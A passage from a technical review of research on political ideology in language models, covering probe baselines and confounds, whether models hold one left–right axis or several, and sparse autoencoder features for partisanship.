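Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, so we can calculate exactly how much party contributes. Suppose two parties are the same size, their scores don't overlap, and each member's rank is a fraction from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The ranks have a variance of 1/12. The average rank is 1/4 for Democrats and 3/4 for Republicans, so the variance between the parties is 1/16, three quarters of the total.

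Suppose that a probe detects party and nothing else. If it gives every member of a party the same score, its correlation with the true order is √(3/4), which is the 0.87 given earlier. If it puts all the Democrats to the left of all the Republicans but orders the members of each party at random, the correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. The same reasoning covers a probe that separates the parties perfectly and also has some success inside them. If w is the average rank correlation within the parties, then

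ρ = 0.75 + 0.25w

No single head did better than a probe that gives everyone in a party the same score, and among the averages of 32 heads, only Vicuna's, at 0.885, did so by more than a tiny margin. That standard is harsh because ridge regression gives practically every lawmaker a different score. The fairer baseline is 0.75, which the real probes beat by about a tenth.

The formula then gives a within-party correlation of roughly 0.4 for single heads and 0.5 for the averages. These estimates assume that no Democrat ends up to the right of a Republican. Choosing the best of 1,024 heads could also, by itself, lift a party-only probe from 0.75 to about 0.78. On this evidence, the probes probably capture some of the order within parties, but much less than a headline figure of 0.87 suggests.

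A direct test would compute the correlation separately for Democrats and Republicans. A probe that detects only party would show a correlation of about zero within each party. Kim and colleagues don't report these correlations in the main text or appendix, although their code and data are public and the calculation would be quick.

Another option is to shuffle the scores only within each party, refit the probe and see how much of its correlation remains. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this design to test probes that predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, so a control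 probe could learn only position. The real probes beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam used.

Fitting the probe on Democrats and testing it on Republicans would be an even tougher test. If a direction that separates Warren from Manchin also separated Susan Collins from Rand Paul, party couldn't explain the separation.

For testing a probe within one party, scores that allow for protest votes, like those of Fowler and Lewis, would be better labels than DW-NOMINATE. A probe could also do well by using the sex, ethnicity or home region that a member's name suggests, since these are related to the member's place within the party. Researchers could check for this by predicting the scores from those facts alone and seeing how much the probe adds.

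### Names, authors and wording

Tam's probe works from text, so it could rely on a different set of stand-ins for ideology, the most obvious being names. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, collected more than three million utterances from 16,130 congressional hearings and trained a classifier to identify the party of the member asking a question. The classifier was right 92 per cent of the time with the speakers' names left in and 59 per cent with them removed. Always guessing the larger party would have been right about 52 per cent of the time.

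Rudra and colleagues attribute the jump to partisan patterns in how people write about politicians, which the underlying language model had learned. The classifier may also have learned each member's party during training, since the same members ask questions for years. In either case, the classifier relied mostly on the names. To rule this out for tweets, a researcher could replace every name, handle and hashtag with a neutral placeholder and retrain the probe.

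A tweet can reveal its author even if it contains no names. Tam gives Rand Paul's "Happy Festivus" tweet, which he posts every December, as an example of a tweet with no partisan content. But if one year's Festivus tweet is in the training data and another year's is in the test data, a probe can learn to associate the word with a Republican and label the test tweet correctly.

*We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), a study of news articles, tests whether a classifier has learned to recognise outlets instead of ideology, which could happen because most articles share the political label of the outlet that published them. The researchers set aside 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets. They trained once with no other articles from those outlets, and once with the outlets' remaining 5,470 articles added back to the training and tuning data. The test articles were the same both times, so any gap in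 performance comes from having seen the outlet before. Tam could do the same with fifty members of Congress, training once with their other tweets and once without.

A probe may also be measuring vocabulary. A bag-of-words baseline predicts the label from counts of words or short phrases, without a language model. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) includes such a baseline, fitted to congressional speeches from 2015 and 2016. It predicted members' DW-NOMINATE scores from two-word phrases, with a correlation of 0.849 on held-out data from Congress. That is close to the 0.854 of Llama's best head, though the two studies used different inputs and kinds of correlation.

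On segments of television news that people had rated, the same baseline scored only 0.225, because it had learned how members of Congress talk and television presenters talk differently. Kim and colleagues' probes transferred much better from lawmakers to news outlets, which counts in their favour.

Tam reports neither a bag-of-words baseline nor a test on another kind of text. The low AUC in her earliest layers can't replace the baseline, because she took each activation at the tweet's last token, where the earliest layers have brought in little information from the preceding words. A classifier that counts every word in the tweet might score much higher than 0.53. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.935 at layer 18 depends on Llama's computation.

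Topic is another likely stand-in for ideology. If one party tweets more about the border and the other more about voting rights, a probe can succeed by detecting the topic. Performance varied widely by topic in the hearings data, where Rudra and colleagues' classifier beat the baseline by almost 11 points on veterans' affairs but did slightly worse than the baseline on the committee that handles taxes. The test is to train on every topic except one and measure performance on the one left out.

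The party in power may matter too. For the House Armed Services Committee, the classifier beat the baseline by nearly five points when one party controlled the White House and both chambers, but did not beat it when control was split. Most of Tam's tweets come from the presidencies of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Training on one presidency and testing on the other would show whether the probe had partly learned to detect complaints about the current administration.

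Register, the style and format of a text, is harder to isolate. In the hearings, Republicans used more assertive and hedging words and Democrats used more positive ones, but a classifier using only measures of style and tone was right 53.75 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The parties' tweets may differ more in register, and a feature tied to register seems to explain an apparent Republican offset in Llama's own scores. A researcher could test for register by rewriting each tweet in the same plain style, keeping its position, and checking whether its score changes.

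Some researchers avoid differences in topic and authorship by having another language model write matched left-wing and right-wing statements. But a model that writes a thousand conservative statements may repeat the same few phrases, and a probe could learn these phrases instead of the positions. A bag-of-words baseline that scored close to 100 per cent on such statements would be a warning sign of this. A better test is to train the probe on the generated statements and then apply it to text that people wrote.

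### What each label counts as the truth

The checks so far all assume the labels are valid, but votes, party membership and outlet ratings measure different things. DW-NOMINATE, the score based on votes, is the only one of the three that both distinguishes between members of the same party and is based on their actions. Besides the problem of protest votes, it covers only questions that reached a recorded vote. As Rudra and colleagues note, much of the conflict happens earlier, when committees decide what to debate. The score also describes a person rather than a text, so a senator's tweets about taxes and about a football match would have the same label.

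Party membership has the same drawback and is a cruder measure, though people rarely dispute who belongs to which party. Tam leaves the relation between party and ideology to later work.

Outlet ratings depend on content, but an average over many articles can be wrong about any single one. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) used articles from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, each rated for its leaning by an annotator, who judged many articles from all three outlets to be centrist. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by rating whole outlets, but it would affect any study that trained a probe on articles labeled with their outlets' scores.

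Political scientists also survey experts, who place each party on a left–right scale. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that parties' votes could account for between 81 and 97 per cent of the variance in the experts' scores, which covered left and right and a second scale from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. Votes and expert opinion therefore broadly agree about parties, at least in the cases studied. Comparing whole parties can't show whether they also agree about members of the same party, where political probes most need a reliable label.

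The best labels for a claim about ideology in text would be ratings of each text's position by people who can't see the author's name. Rating all 190,491 tweets would be expensive, but a few thousand would be enough to check whether Tam's direction tracks what a tweet argues or only who wrote it.

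## One left–right axis or several issue dimensions

A probe fitted to DW-NOMINATE scores or party labels predicts a single quantity, so it yields a single direction even if the model has several. The model might represent taxes, abortion and foreign policy along one direction, or it might have a separate direction for each, with the probe picking up a blend. The blend would predict well as long as each person in the data is consistently left or right on all three issues, as most members of Congress now are.

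### What one axis would mean

In the strict sense, a model has one left–right axis if a direction learned from statements about one issue also sorts statements about other issues, shifts the model's stance on them when researchers steer along it, and points nearly the same way as the directions learned from those issues. The usual measure of whether two directions point the same way is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose the direction from left to right is t = (3, 4) for statements about taxes and a = (4, 3) for statements about abortion. Both have length 5, so

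cos(t, a) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

The two directions are almost parallel, about 16 degrees apart. If the direction for foreign policy is f = (4, −3), its cosine with t is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and moving along one of them doesn't change the score on the other. A cosine of −1 would mean that the left on one issue lies in the same direction as the right on the other. In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.2 is far from parallel but also much larger than chance.

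The left–right direction for one issue can sort statements on another issue well even when the two issues' directions are not parallel. Suppose that left and right statements about abortion are 10 units apart along the abortion direction, and that statements on the same side have a standard deviation of 1 unit in every direction. If the tax direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the abortion direction, the two sides are 3 units apart along the tax direction, which would still rank a right-wing abortion statement above a left-wing one about 98 per cent of the time. Good prediction from one issue to another therefore shows that the directions overlap, but the cosine is needed to measure how much.

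A middle position is that issues share a common part and each adds its own. For example, if the vector for taxes is (1, 1, 0) and the vector for abortion is (1, 0, 1), they share the first component and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Some statistical models of lawmakers' votes have this structure. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) gives each lawmaker a general position plus an adjustment for each issue, and uses a bill's text to determine which adjustments apply. If every adjustment is zero, it becomes the ordinary one-dimensional model.

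### Four dimensions instead of one

Hu and colleagues argue that "left" and "right" mean different things on different issues, so a single axis combines ideas that should be separate. Their example is France's National Front, a party usually described as far right that has backed left-leaning economic policies. They instead use four dimensions from an online quiz called 8values, each with a left and a right end.

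To get statements for each dimension, Hu and colleagues took 970 news headlines from AllSides on 17 topics and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to comment on each one from both ends of the dimension. They told it to pretend to be a left- or right-leaning assistant that supported a particular idea, such as wealth redistribution or a flat tax. They then ran the statements through eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and recorded the activation at the last token.

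They extracted a direction from these activations in three ways. The first is a mean-difference direction like Tam's. The second takes the difference within each pair of opposed statements and finds the line along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. The third is a logistic probe. The share of held-out statements that each method classified correctly in Llama 3 8B, at its best layer, was as follows:

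| Dimension (left end / right end) | Average difference | Principal component | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (equality / market) | 97.1% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Diplomatic (globe / nation) | 98.2% | 83.0% | 99.1% |
| Civil (liberty / authority) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 91.6% |
| Society (progress / tradition) | 87.1% | 80.8% | 96.5% |

Across the eight models, the probe's average ranged from 91.8 per cent in the smallest Gemma to 96.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The principal component did little better than chance in four of them.

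Hu and colleagues then compared the directions at each layer. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the principal-component vector for economic equality, which they class as left-wing, had a similarity of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, which they class as right-wing. By layer 28 the similarity had fallen to −0.17. They interpret this as the model not distinguishing left from right in its early layers and separating them later.

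By convention, the right-leaning vector in each dimension is the reverse of the left-leaning one, so the same result means that the economic left and the civil left pointed in nearly opposite directions at layer 8, with a cosine of about −0.85. At layer 28 their cosine was about 0.17, which is well above chance but shows only a small shared component. Other pairs overlapped in more expected ways. For example, tradition and authority, both on the right in this scheme, were positively correlated in the early layers.

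Hu and colleagues also use tests on new data to argue that the finer dimensions capture something a single axis misses. A probe trained on all four dimensions together, with only left and right as labels, also did fairly well on held-out statements of the same kind. But its accuracy fell on statements based on the 8values quiz and on an AllSides bias quiz, while the four specialised probes remained accurate.

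### How much of the separation the data built in

Hu and colleagues say in their preprint that they assume the representations of the four dimensions don't overlap, because the dimensions themselves don't. That sentence isn't in the main text of the version published in 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference. They still measured the cosines, and the 0.85 at layer 8 shows that the assumption was wrong for at least one early layer. But the way they made the data would push the directions apart whatever the model does.

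Each dimension has its own headlines and its own list of ideas. Economic statements come from news about jobs, taxes and banking, and society statements come from news about religion, education and culture. Subtracting the left statement from the right one removes the shared headline, but leaves the contrast between "redistribution" and "free market" for the economy and between "progress" and "tradition" for society. The directions could differ because these words differ, even if the model also has a common left–right axis.

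The lists may also explain the early overlap. "Regulation" appears among the ideas for both economic equality and civil authority. Early layers depend heavily on wording, so a shared word could bring the two vectors together. The overlap might also reflect a real similarity, since a planned economy and a centralised state both involve more government control. At layer 20 of the same model, statements for the market were still mixed with statements for liberty, two positions that libertarians combine. Hu and colleagues call this a confound, but it could equally be a second political axis, running from more government to less.

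The labels also put the single-axis probe at a disadvantage, because it has to learn that support for regulation is left-wing in economics and right-wing in civil matters. Guns are harder still because they fall under the civil dimension, where the left end is liberty, but the American left generally wants more gun control. GPT-4o would have received conflicting instructions on guns, to be left-leaning and to support liberty. This may be one reason the civil probe was the least accurate of the four in all eight models.

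The results on new data may even support a shared axis. In one comparison, Hu and colleagues tested each specialised probe on all the new statements, including those from the other three dimensions. If the economic probe stayed accurate there, it must have sorted statements about liberty and tradition, as it would if the dimensions shared a left–right axis. However, the text in the detection tests ended with the words "The leaning is", so a probe may have detected the answer the model was about to give, which would be "left" or "right" for every dimension.

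One missing baseline is the cosine similarity between two probes trained on separate halves of the economic data. Their directions would differ somewhat by chance, so the gap between economic and civil probes would be evidence of separate dimensions only if it were larger. A fairer design would also use the same headlines for all four dimensions and test each dimension's probe on the other three, preferably on text that people wrote.

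### Congress and the European Parliament

A direction that works only for American politics would be a weak candidate for a general left–right axis. In a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment using the 695 members of the European Parliament, from 15 countries, who served between 1999 and 2004. The labels were left–right scores that political scientists had computed from roll-call votes with the NOMINATE method. Only the year and the name of the institution changed in the prompts.

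The best attention head for each group of lawmakers reached these Spearman correlations:

| Prompt and lawmakers | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–21 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US Congress, 2019–21, name-reversal prompt | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Probes on the three US Congresses from 1999 to 2005 reached between 0.798 and 0.874, so the age of the data doesn't explain the European gap. Nourji suggests that European members appear less often in English text and that the European left–right line may not match the American one. The distribution of the ideology scores is another likely reason. In Congress, a probe that detects only party already reaches about 0.75, but the European Parliament has several party groups, which makes it harder to score well from party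 alone.

Nourji then tested whether the same heads predicted the scores best in both places. For each model, he correlated how well each head predicted the American scores with how well it predicted the European scores. The correlation was 0.85 in Llama 2, 0.92 in Llama 3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen. Between different US Congresses it was 0.95 to 0.99. With shuffled scores, correlations stayed below 0.25.

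As a control, the name-reversal prompt asked the model to spell an American politician's name backwards, a task with no political content. The heads still predicted ideology well, as the table shows, so a name alone carries a good deal of political information. But the ranking of heads under this prompt correlated with the political rankings at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the two legislatures share part of their structure and that some of it is tied to the politicians' identities.

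This is decent evidence that the models process American and European politicians in the same heads, but it doesn't show that the two groups share an axis. A head in Llama 2 outputs 128 numbers, so it could hold an American direction and a European one at right angles to each other. The heads that rank highly might just be those that carry information of any kind about a named person to the end of the prompt. The control doesn't rule this out, since spelling a name backwards may not use these heads in the same way. Predicting the politicians' ages from the original prompts would be a better control. To test for a shared direction, Nourji could apply the American probes to the European members without retraining, or compute the cosine between the two probes in each head.

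Kim and colleagues' American probes ranked parties well in four English-speaking countries and badly in some others. Some of the failures may come from the labels. The left–right scale for party manifestos uses one codebook for all countries and periods, and critics call it inflexible and overly simple, according to *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026).

### The case for one axis and the case for several

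The best argument for one axis comes from American politics. Kim and colleagues cite research on "partisan sorting", the process by which Americans' party loyalties and policy views have come to line up. In that research, a person's position on a single left–right line correlates with their views on the economy, abortion and the environment. A model trained on text by and about such people would benefit from learning one line, because a writer's view on taxes helps predict their view on abortion.

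Their transfer from lawmakers to news outlets shows that the direction carries over from one kind of speaker to another. This is limited support for a single left–right axis, because an outlet's bias score, like a lawmaker's, is an average over many issues, so the test can't show whether the direction carries over across issues. Their steering experiment is better evidence that it does, because the same direction shifted stances on all nine issues they tried, though by uneven amounts.

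A single left–right axis fits the positions of ordinary Americans less well than those of their representatives. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) applied principal component analysis to survey respondents' positions. All issues loaded in the same direction on the first component, which ran from liberal to conservative, and all the correlations between issues were positive. But the second component accounted for almost as much variance as the first. Each person answered on only four issues, so the exact pattern is uncertain. It is still what one would expect if a shared left–right dimension left much of the variation in positions unexplained.

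Steering a model on one issue can also move it on another. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used four personas that specified positions on the economy and government, but not on progress versus tradition. The models still moved on that third axis. Depending on the model, scores on it differed by 32 to 62 percentage points across the personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. However, only the right-wing authoritarian persona moved models to the side of tradition. The other three left every model on the side of progress. If a strict single axis explained the models' positions, the right-wing libertarian persona should have moved them to the side of tradition too.

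*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that further training a model on right- or left-leaning material also shifted its choices between literal directions, such as clockwise and anticlockwise or port and starboard. The original model chose the right-hand option 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 to 55 per cent for copies trained on right-leaning material and 39 to 42 per cent for those trained on left-leaning material. Choices between east and west, which have no verbal link to the political right, stayed at 50 per cent. The shifts are modest, but they suggest that the words "left" and "right" themselves link political leaning to literal direction. A probe for a general left–right axis could be picking up some of this verbal association.

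Noise can weaken a mean-difference direction, so the weakness of Tam's is poor evidence for several dimensions, although she takes it as a sign of them. In Hu and colleagues' table, the mean-difference method was nearly as accurate as the probe within a single dimension, on both economic and diplomatic statements. That could be because their matched pairs contain less noise than tweets, or because each dimension is close to one line while party is a mixture of several. Computing a single mean difference over all four of their datasets would help distinguish these explanations. Tam also found that removing her direction left some topics with a slant and made others neutral, and suggests that some topics may lie closer to it than others.

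The case for several axes is stronger in other countries and in earlier periods of US history. DW-NOMINATE needed a second dimension when civil rights divided both parties. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that the first two principal components together explain 66.8 per cent of the variance among members of parliament in Switzerland, which has several large parties. The first component still ordered the parties almost perfectly from left to right, with an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.943, which for six parties means that one pair of neighbours swapped places. So a left–right axis can be the best single summary of a party system and still miss much of what divides it.

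*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* places models on the two scales its experts use for European parties, economic left–right and libertarian–nationalist. When placed among Spanish parties, the models fell almost on a straight diagonal, with those further left on economics also more libertarian. Their expressed positions in the Spanish case therefore varied along roughly one dimension, but this is little evidence of how many ideological directions each model has in its internal representations.

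The evidence best fits the middle position for American politics. Issues seem to share a left–right part, and each also has a part of its own, in proportions that change between layers. The 0.17 figure at layer 28 of Llama 3 8B, if it holds up on better data, would make the shared part small for at least one pair of dimensions. For countries with many parties, Kim and colleagues propose describing each politician as a blend of several extreme types instead of a point on a line. Blends of three types form a triangle, so they already need two dimensions.

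The European data Nourji used would allow a direct test. They include a second score for each member, from support for European integration to opposition, but he left it out. If a probe could predict that score, and its direction in the same heads were nearly at right angles to the left–right one, the models would have a second political axis that the American studies could not have found.

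## Partisan features found by sparse autoencoders

Tam notes that her linear probe can't show whether Llama's partisan direction is one feature or a weighted sum of several, such as hostility to the president, crime and voting rights, because a linear probe always returns a single direction. To find out, she trained a sparse autoencoder on the same activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

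Many researchers think that a model stores far more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, with one number per feature and nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

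z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ. It pushes most of the values to zero and shrinks the values that stay above zero. If a single feature of length 1 would fit best with a value of 2.1, and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest at 2.1 − 0.4/2 = 1.9.

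The TopK rule avoids this. The encoder computes E(x − b), keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly, and training needs no penalty.

Take x = (3.1, 2.2, 1.5), b = (1, 1, 0), k = 2 and a dictionary of four features:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₄ = (0.6, 0, −0.8)

Let the encoder score each feature by projecting x − b = (2.1, 1.2, 1.5) onto its direction, which is how Gao and colleagues set up the encoder before training. The scores are 2.1, 1.2, 1.92 and 0.06. TopK keeps the first and third, and the decoder gives

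x̂ = (1, 1, 0) + 2.1 × d₁ + 1.92 × d₃ = (3.10, 2.15, 1.54)

This reconstruction is close to x and uses two of the four features. Suppose a probe had found the partisan direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The score of x along it is 3.06. The probe alone would give only this total, while the autoencoder splits it into 0.60 from the constants b, 1.26 from the first feature, 1.23 from the third and −0.03 from the reconstruction error.

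### The partisan direction in a dictionary of 32,768

Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features, eight times the 4,096 numbers in each Llama activation. Her first attempt, with the L1 penalty, reconstructed the activations well, but more than 27,000 features were active on average. With over six times as many active features as there are numbers to reconstruct, a good reconstruction is easy to get and isn't very informative. She switched to TopK with k = 64, so only 0.2 per cent of the dictionary is active on any tweet. She also tried compressing the activations first, which lowered AUC by about two points, and training one dictionary on several middle layers together. The multi-layer dictionary did about as well, but she couldn't use it to intervene at a particular layer.

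Tam trained a new probe on the feature values to see how much partisan information they retained. At layer 18 it reached an AUC of 0.911, against 0.935 for the probe on raw activations. At the final layer, both probes reached about 0.94. Tam concludes that the model first represents partisanship across many directions and then consolidates it into fewer features.

That may be so, but the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, with no special weight on politics. It can therefore lose partisan information wherever that information makes up a small share of the variation, and that share could change from layer to layer even if the number of partisan directions stayed the same. Results for several values of k would help, but she reports them only for k = 64.

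In this dictionary, at least, the partisan direction is a sum of many small contributions rather than a single feature. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam adds various directions to the layer 18 activation at equal strength and measures how far the partisan score moves. Adding the probe's own direction moves it by 12.00, while adding the most readable Republican feature moves it by 1.46, which implies a cosine similarity of about 0.12 between the two. For the most readable Democratic feature, the similarity to the probe's direction is about −0.11. Both are well above, in magnitude, the roughly 0.016 that random directions would give, but neither feature is close to the partisan direction itself.

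### Five readable features

Tam ranked the features by the size of their coefficients in the second probe, then read the thirty tweets that most strongly activated each of the top features. She recognised political content in five of the top ten. The labels below come from her two papers, and the first paper describes only two of the five.

| Feature | Party of its top thirty tweets | First label | Later label |
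|---|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy | Attacks on Biden |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Voting rights and democracy | Progressive legislative advocacy |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | – | Republican opposition framing |
| 27872 | 29 Republican | – | Crime and inflation |
| 12677 | 28 Democratic | – | Social justice, on abortion and guns |

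Splits this lopsided are unlikely to be due to chance. If both parties posted equally often and the thirty tweets were independent, a feature unrelated to party would split 28 to 2 or worse about once in a million times, so such a split would probably not appear even among 32,768 features. But the tweets may not be independent, because members often repeat their own phrases and their party's slogans, and thirty near-copies of one message are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

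The other features in the top ten are harder to interpret. Feature 7612 fires on heated rhetoric from both parties, and its top thirty tweets split 16 to 14 between them. Tam thinks it ranks highly because its activation varies a lot, not because it indicates either party. It could also serve as a correction. If a feature for Republican attacks also fires weakly on angry Democratic tweets, a probe can improve its predictions by subtracting a general anger feature. A large coefficient therefore doesn't show that a feature is partisan on its own.

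A person chose each of these names, and *The Neutral Mask* calls the inspection "interpretive rather than automated". Names chosen this way can conflict. Feature 19268 is apparently labeled as both voting rights and progressive advocacy in the same dictionary, but only a progressive advocacy feature should activate on a tweet supporting a higher minimum wage.

Separating policy features from style features also takes judgement. The same paper classes feature 25717 as register, although its label is "energy/taxes/spending". This feature aligns with the partisan direction nearly as closely as feature 9036 does.

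### What the top thirty tweets leave out

With 190,491 tweets and 64 active features on each, an average feature fires on about 370 tweets, so its top thirty tweets are the strongest 8 per cent. The weaker ones may look quite different. Feature 12677, labelled social justice, fired on six of the 84 short prompts that Tam ran through the base version of Llama. Three were about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, and the other three were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

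Gao and colleagues warn of a related "illusion" of interpretability, in which a label is much too broad. They describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scores well on an automated test because it covers every case where the feature fires, but it also covers many cases where the feature doesn't fire. "Attacks on Biden" could be too broad in the same way. Republican members posted thousands of tweets attacking Biden, and nobody has reported what share of them activates feature 9036. Someone could check by collecting such tweets without looking at the feature, then counting how many activate it.

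A feature may also have no real link to the label. Enkhbayar tested for this on film reviews by comparing each of 512 features with an artificial decoy that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. Only 129 features predicted the label clearly better than their decoys, and some did worse. The failure rate for film reviews is weak evidence about political features, but the same test would work on Tam's features and party labels. The splits in the table are partly circular evidence, because Tam picked these features for separating the parties and then checked them on the same tweets.

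### When a label doesn't match what the feature does

A label describes the texts on which a feature fires, but adding the feature's direction to the activations doesn't always make the model write that sort of text. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B whose strongest examples were statements like "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 97 per cent of the model's answers to three open-ended questions contained such a disclaimer. Steering against the feature at moderate strength cut this to 61 per cent. But every answer now used "we", up from 6 per cent, a change nobody could have predicted from the label. The text was as varied and fluent as unsteered text.

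The result was less clean in a small Qwen model, where a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of repetition. Some features behaved as their labels suggest, including one for people making art, which produced steadily more philosophical vocabulary as the strength rose. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further clear cases of a mismatch between label and effect, and they decline to estimate how common such mismatches are. They recommend testing a feature at several strengths in both directions before naming it.

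The best-known test of labels for political features is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). It steered 29 of the millions of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and measured how each one changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. A computer had written the features' labels. Turning up the feature labeled as anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points over the range tested, and turning up the one labeled as left-wing ideology lowered that share by 47. Both results were consistent with the labels.

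The features did worse on immigration. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the immigration feature raised them by only 3.9. This may be partly because the immigration feature was loosely labelled. The full list of features in Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, describes it more narrowly, as firing on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers. Anthropic also acknowledges that a feature can fire on a topic without favouring either side of it.

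Instructions can also produce the spillover from abortion to immigration. Durmus reports that the model gave anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time when instructed to be generally in favour of abortion rights, and 51 per cent when instructed to be generally against abortion. A more strongly worded instruction in favour of abortion rights gave 41 per cent, which is hard to explain. The model seems to connect the two issues whether it is steered by features or by instructions, as one would expect if American political issues share a left–right component. If so, the anti-abortion feature's label is accurate but incomplete, because the feature also represents some general conservatism.

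A better way to label features is to start from texts people have already sorted. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject. They measured how often each feature fired within each post, then matched it to the tag it predicted best, counting both missed posts and false alarms. They also discarded features that showed little sign of affecting the model's output. Features labelled this way steered Gemma 2 much better than earlier results had suggested, though not as well as a written instruction.

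The method was tested on several forums, including a politics forum left out of tuning. The same approach would suit congressional tweets if people first tagged a sample by issue and position. It would replace one reader's impression of thirty tweets with a score that another researcher could reproduce.

### A dictionary built from tweets

Tam trained her dictionary only on congressional tweets, apparently with one activation per tweet, or about six per feature. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 with 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 per feature, and much of that text had nothing to do with politics. A dictionary like Tam's has learned features only for how members of Congress write online. When she applies it to other text, it can represent that text only with those features.

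In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam ran her 84 prompts through the instruction-tuned Llama and found an average partisan score of 0.169, on the Republican side. Feature 32143 contributed most to this score and was the top contributor on 83 of the prompts. Of the tweets that activated it most strongly, 18 were Republican and 2 were Democratic. Their subjects ranged from Afghanistan to fentanyl, but they shared a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal, investigative language. Tam concludes that the feature tracks how the text is written, and that it looks Republican only because Republicans used that format more in these tweets. In a corpus where Democrats wrote most of the formal threads, the same feature might lean Democratic or not lean at all.

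Feature 32143 supplies roughly a seventh of the total push towards the Republicans. About 34 features move the score in that direction by 0.232, and about 30 move it back by 0.191, leaving a net contribution of 0.041. Feature 32143 accounts for 79 per cent of that net figure, which can make its share seem larger than it is because most of the opposing contributions cancel out.

The larger part of the offset, 0.114, comes from the constants b, which are the same for every prompt. Tam explains this as the average position of congressional tweets on the partisan axis, but by her own figures that average must lie between −0.086, the Democratic mean, and 0.080, the Republican mean. Training sets b to whatever helps the reconstruction, so it need not equal the average activation. She may also have computed the two sets of scores on different scales. Either way, this part of the offset results from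 how she trained the dictionary and isn't evidence that Llama leans right.

A dictionary trained on broader text would be a useful check. The AI company Goodfire has released one with about 65,000 features for layer 19 of the same instruction-tuned Llama, one layer above Tam's, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used it in their experiments. Running the 190,491 tweets through it would show whether features for attacks on Biden or for voting rights appear in a dictionary also trained on recipes, computer code and ordinary conversation.

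## Recognising a political view, voicing it and holding it

Researchers who find a partisan direction or feature in a model may say that the model "represents conservatism", which can mean three things. The model may recognise conservatism, in that its activations differ between conservative and liberal text. It may voice conservatism, writing as a conservative would when a prompt calls for it. Or it may hold conservative views, so that its own answers favour them when nobody has asked it to speak for anyone. People who worry about biased chatbots mostly care about which views a model holds, but most of the evidence from probes is about which views it recognises and voices.

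Suppose a user asks a chat model for a statement by Elizabeth Warren on a wealth tax, and the model writes a passionate case for one. The user asks for the same from Rand Paul and gets an equally passionate case against. Then the user asks what the model itself thinks, and it lists arguments on both sides. The two statements gave no reason to expect this answer rather than a yes or a no, since writing well for both senators can't be evidence that the model supports the tax and also that it opposes it. Recognising the senators' views isn't evidence of the model's own view either, because a probe that scores Warren's name low and Paul's high has picked up what the model learned about them.

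A model's answers can also lean politically without the model representing anything political. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a base model because it always chose the first option. On a survey that listed the conservative answer first, that model would have appeared firmly conservative.

### What the published probes learned from

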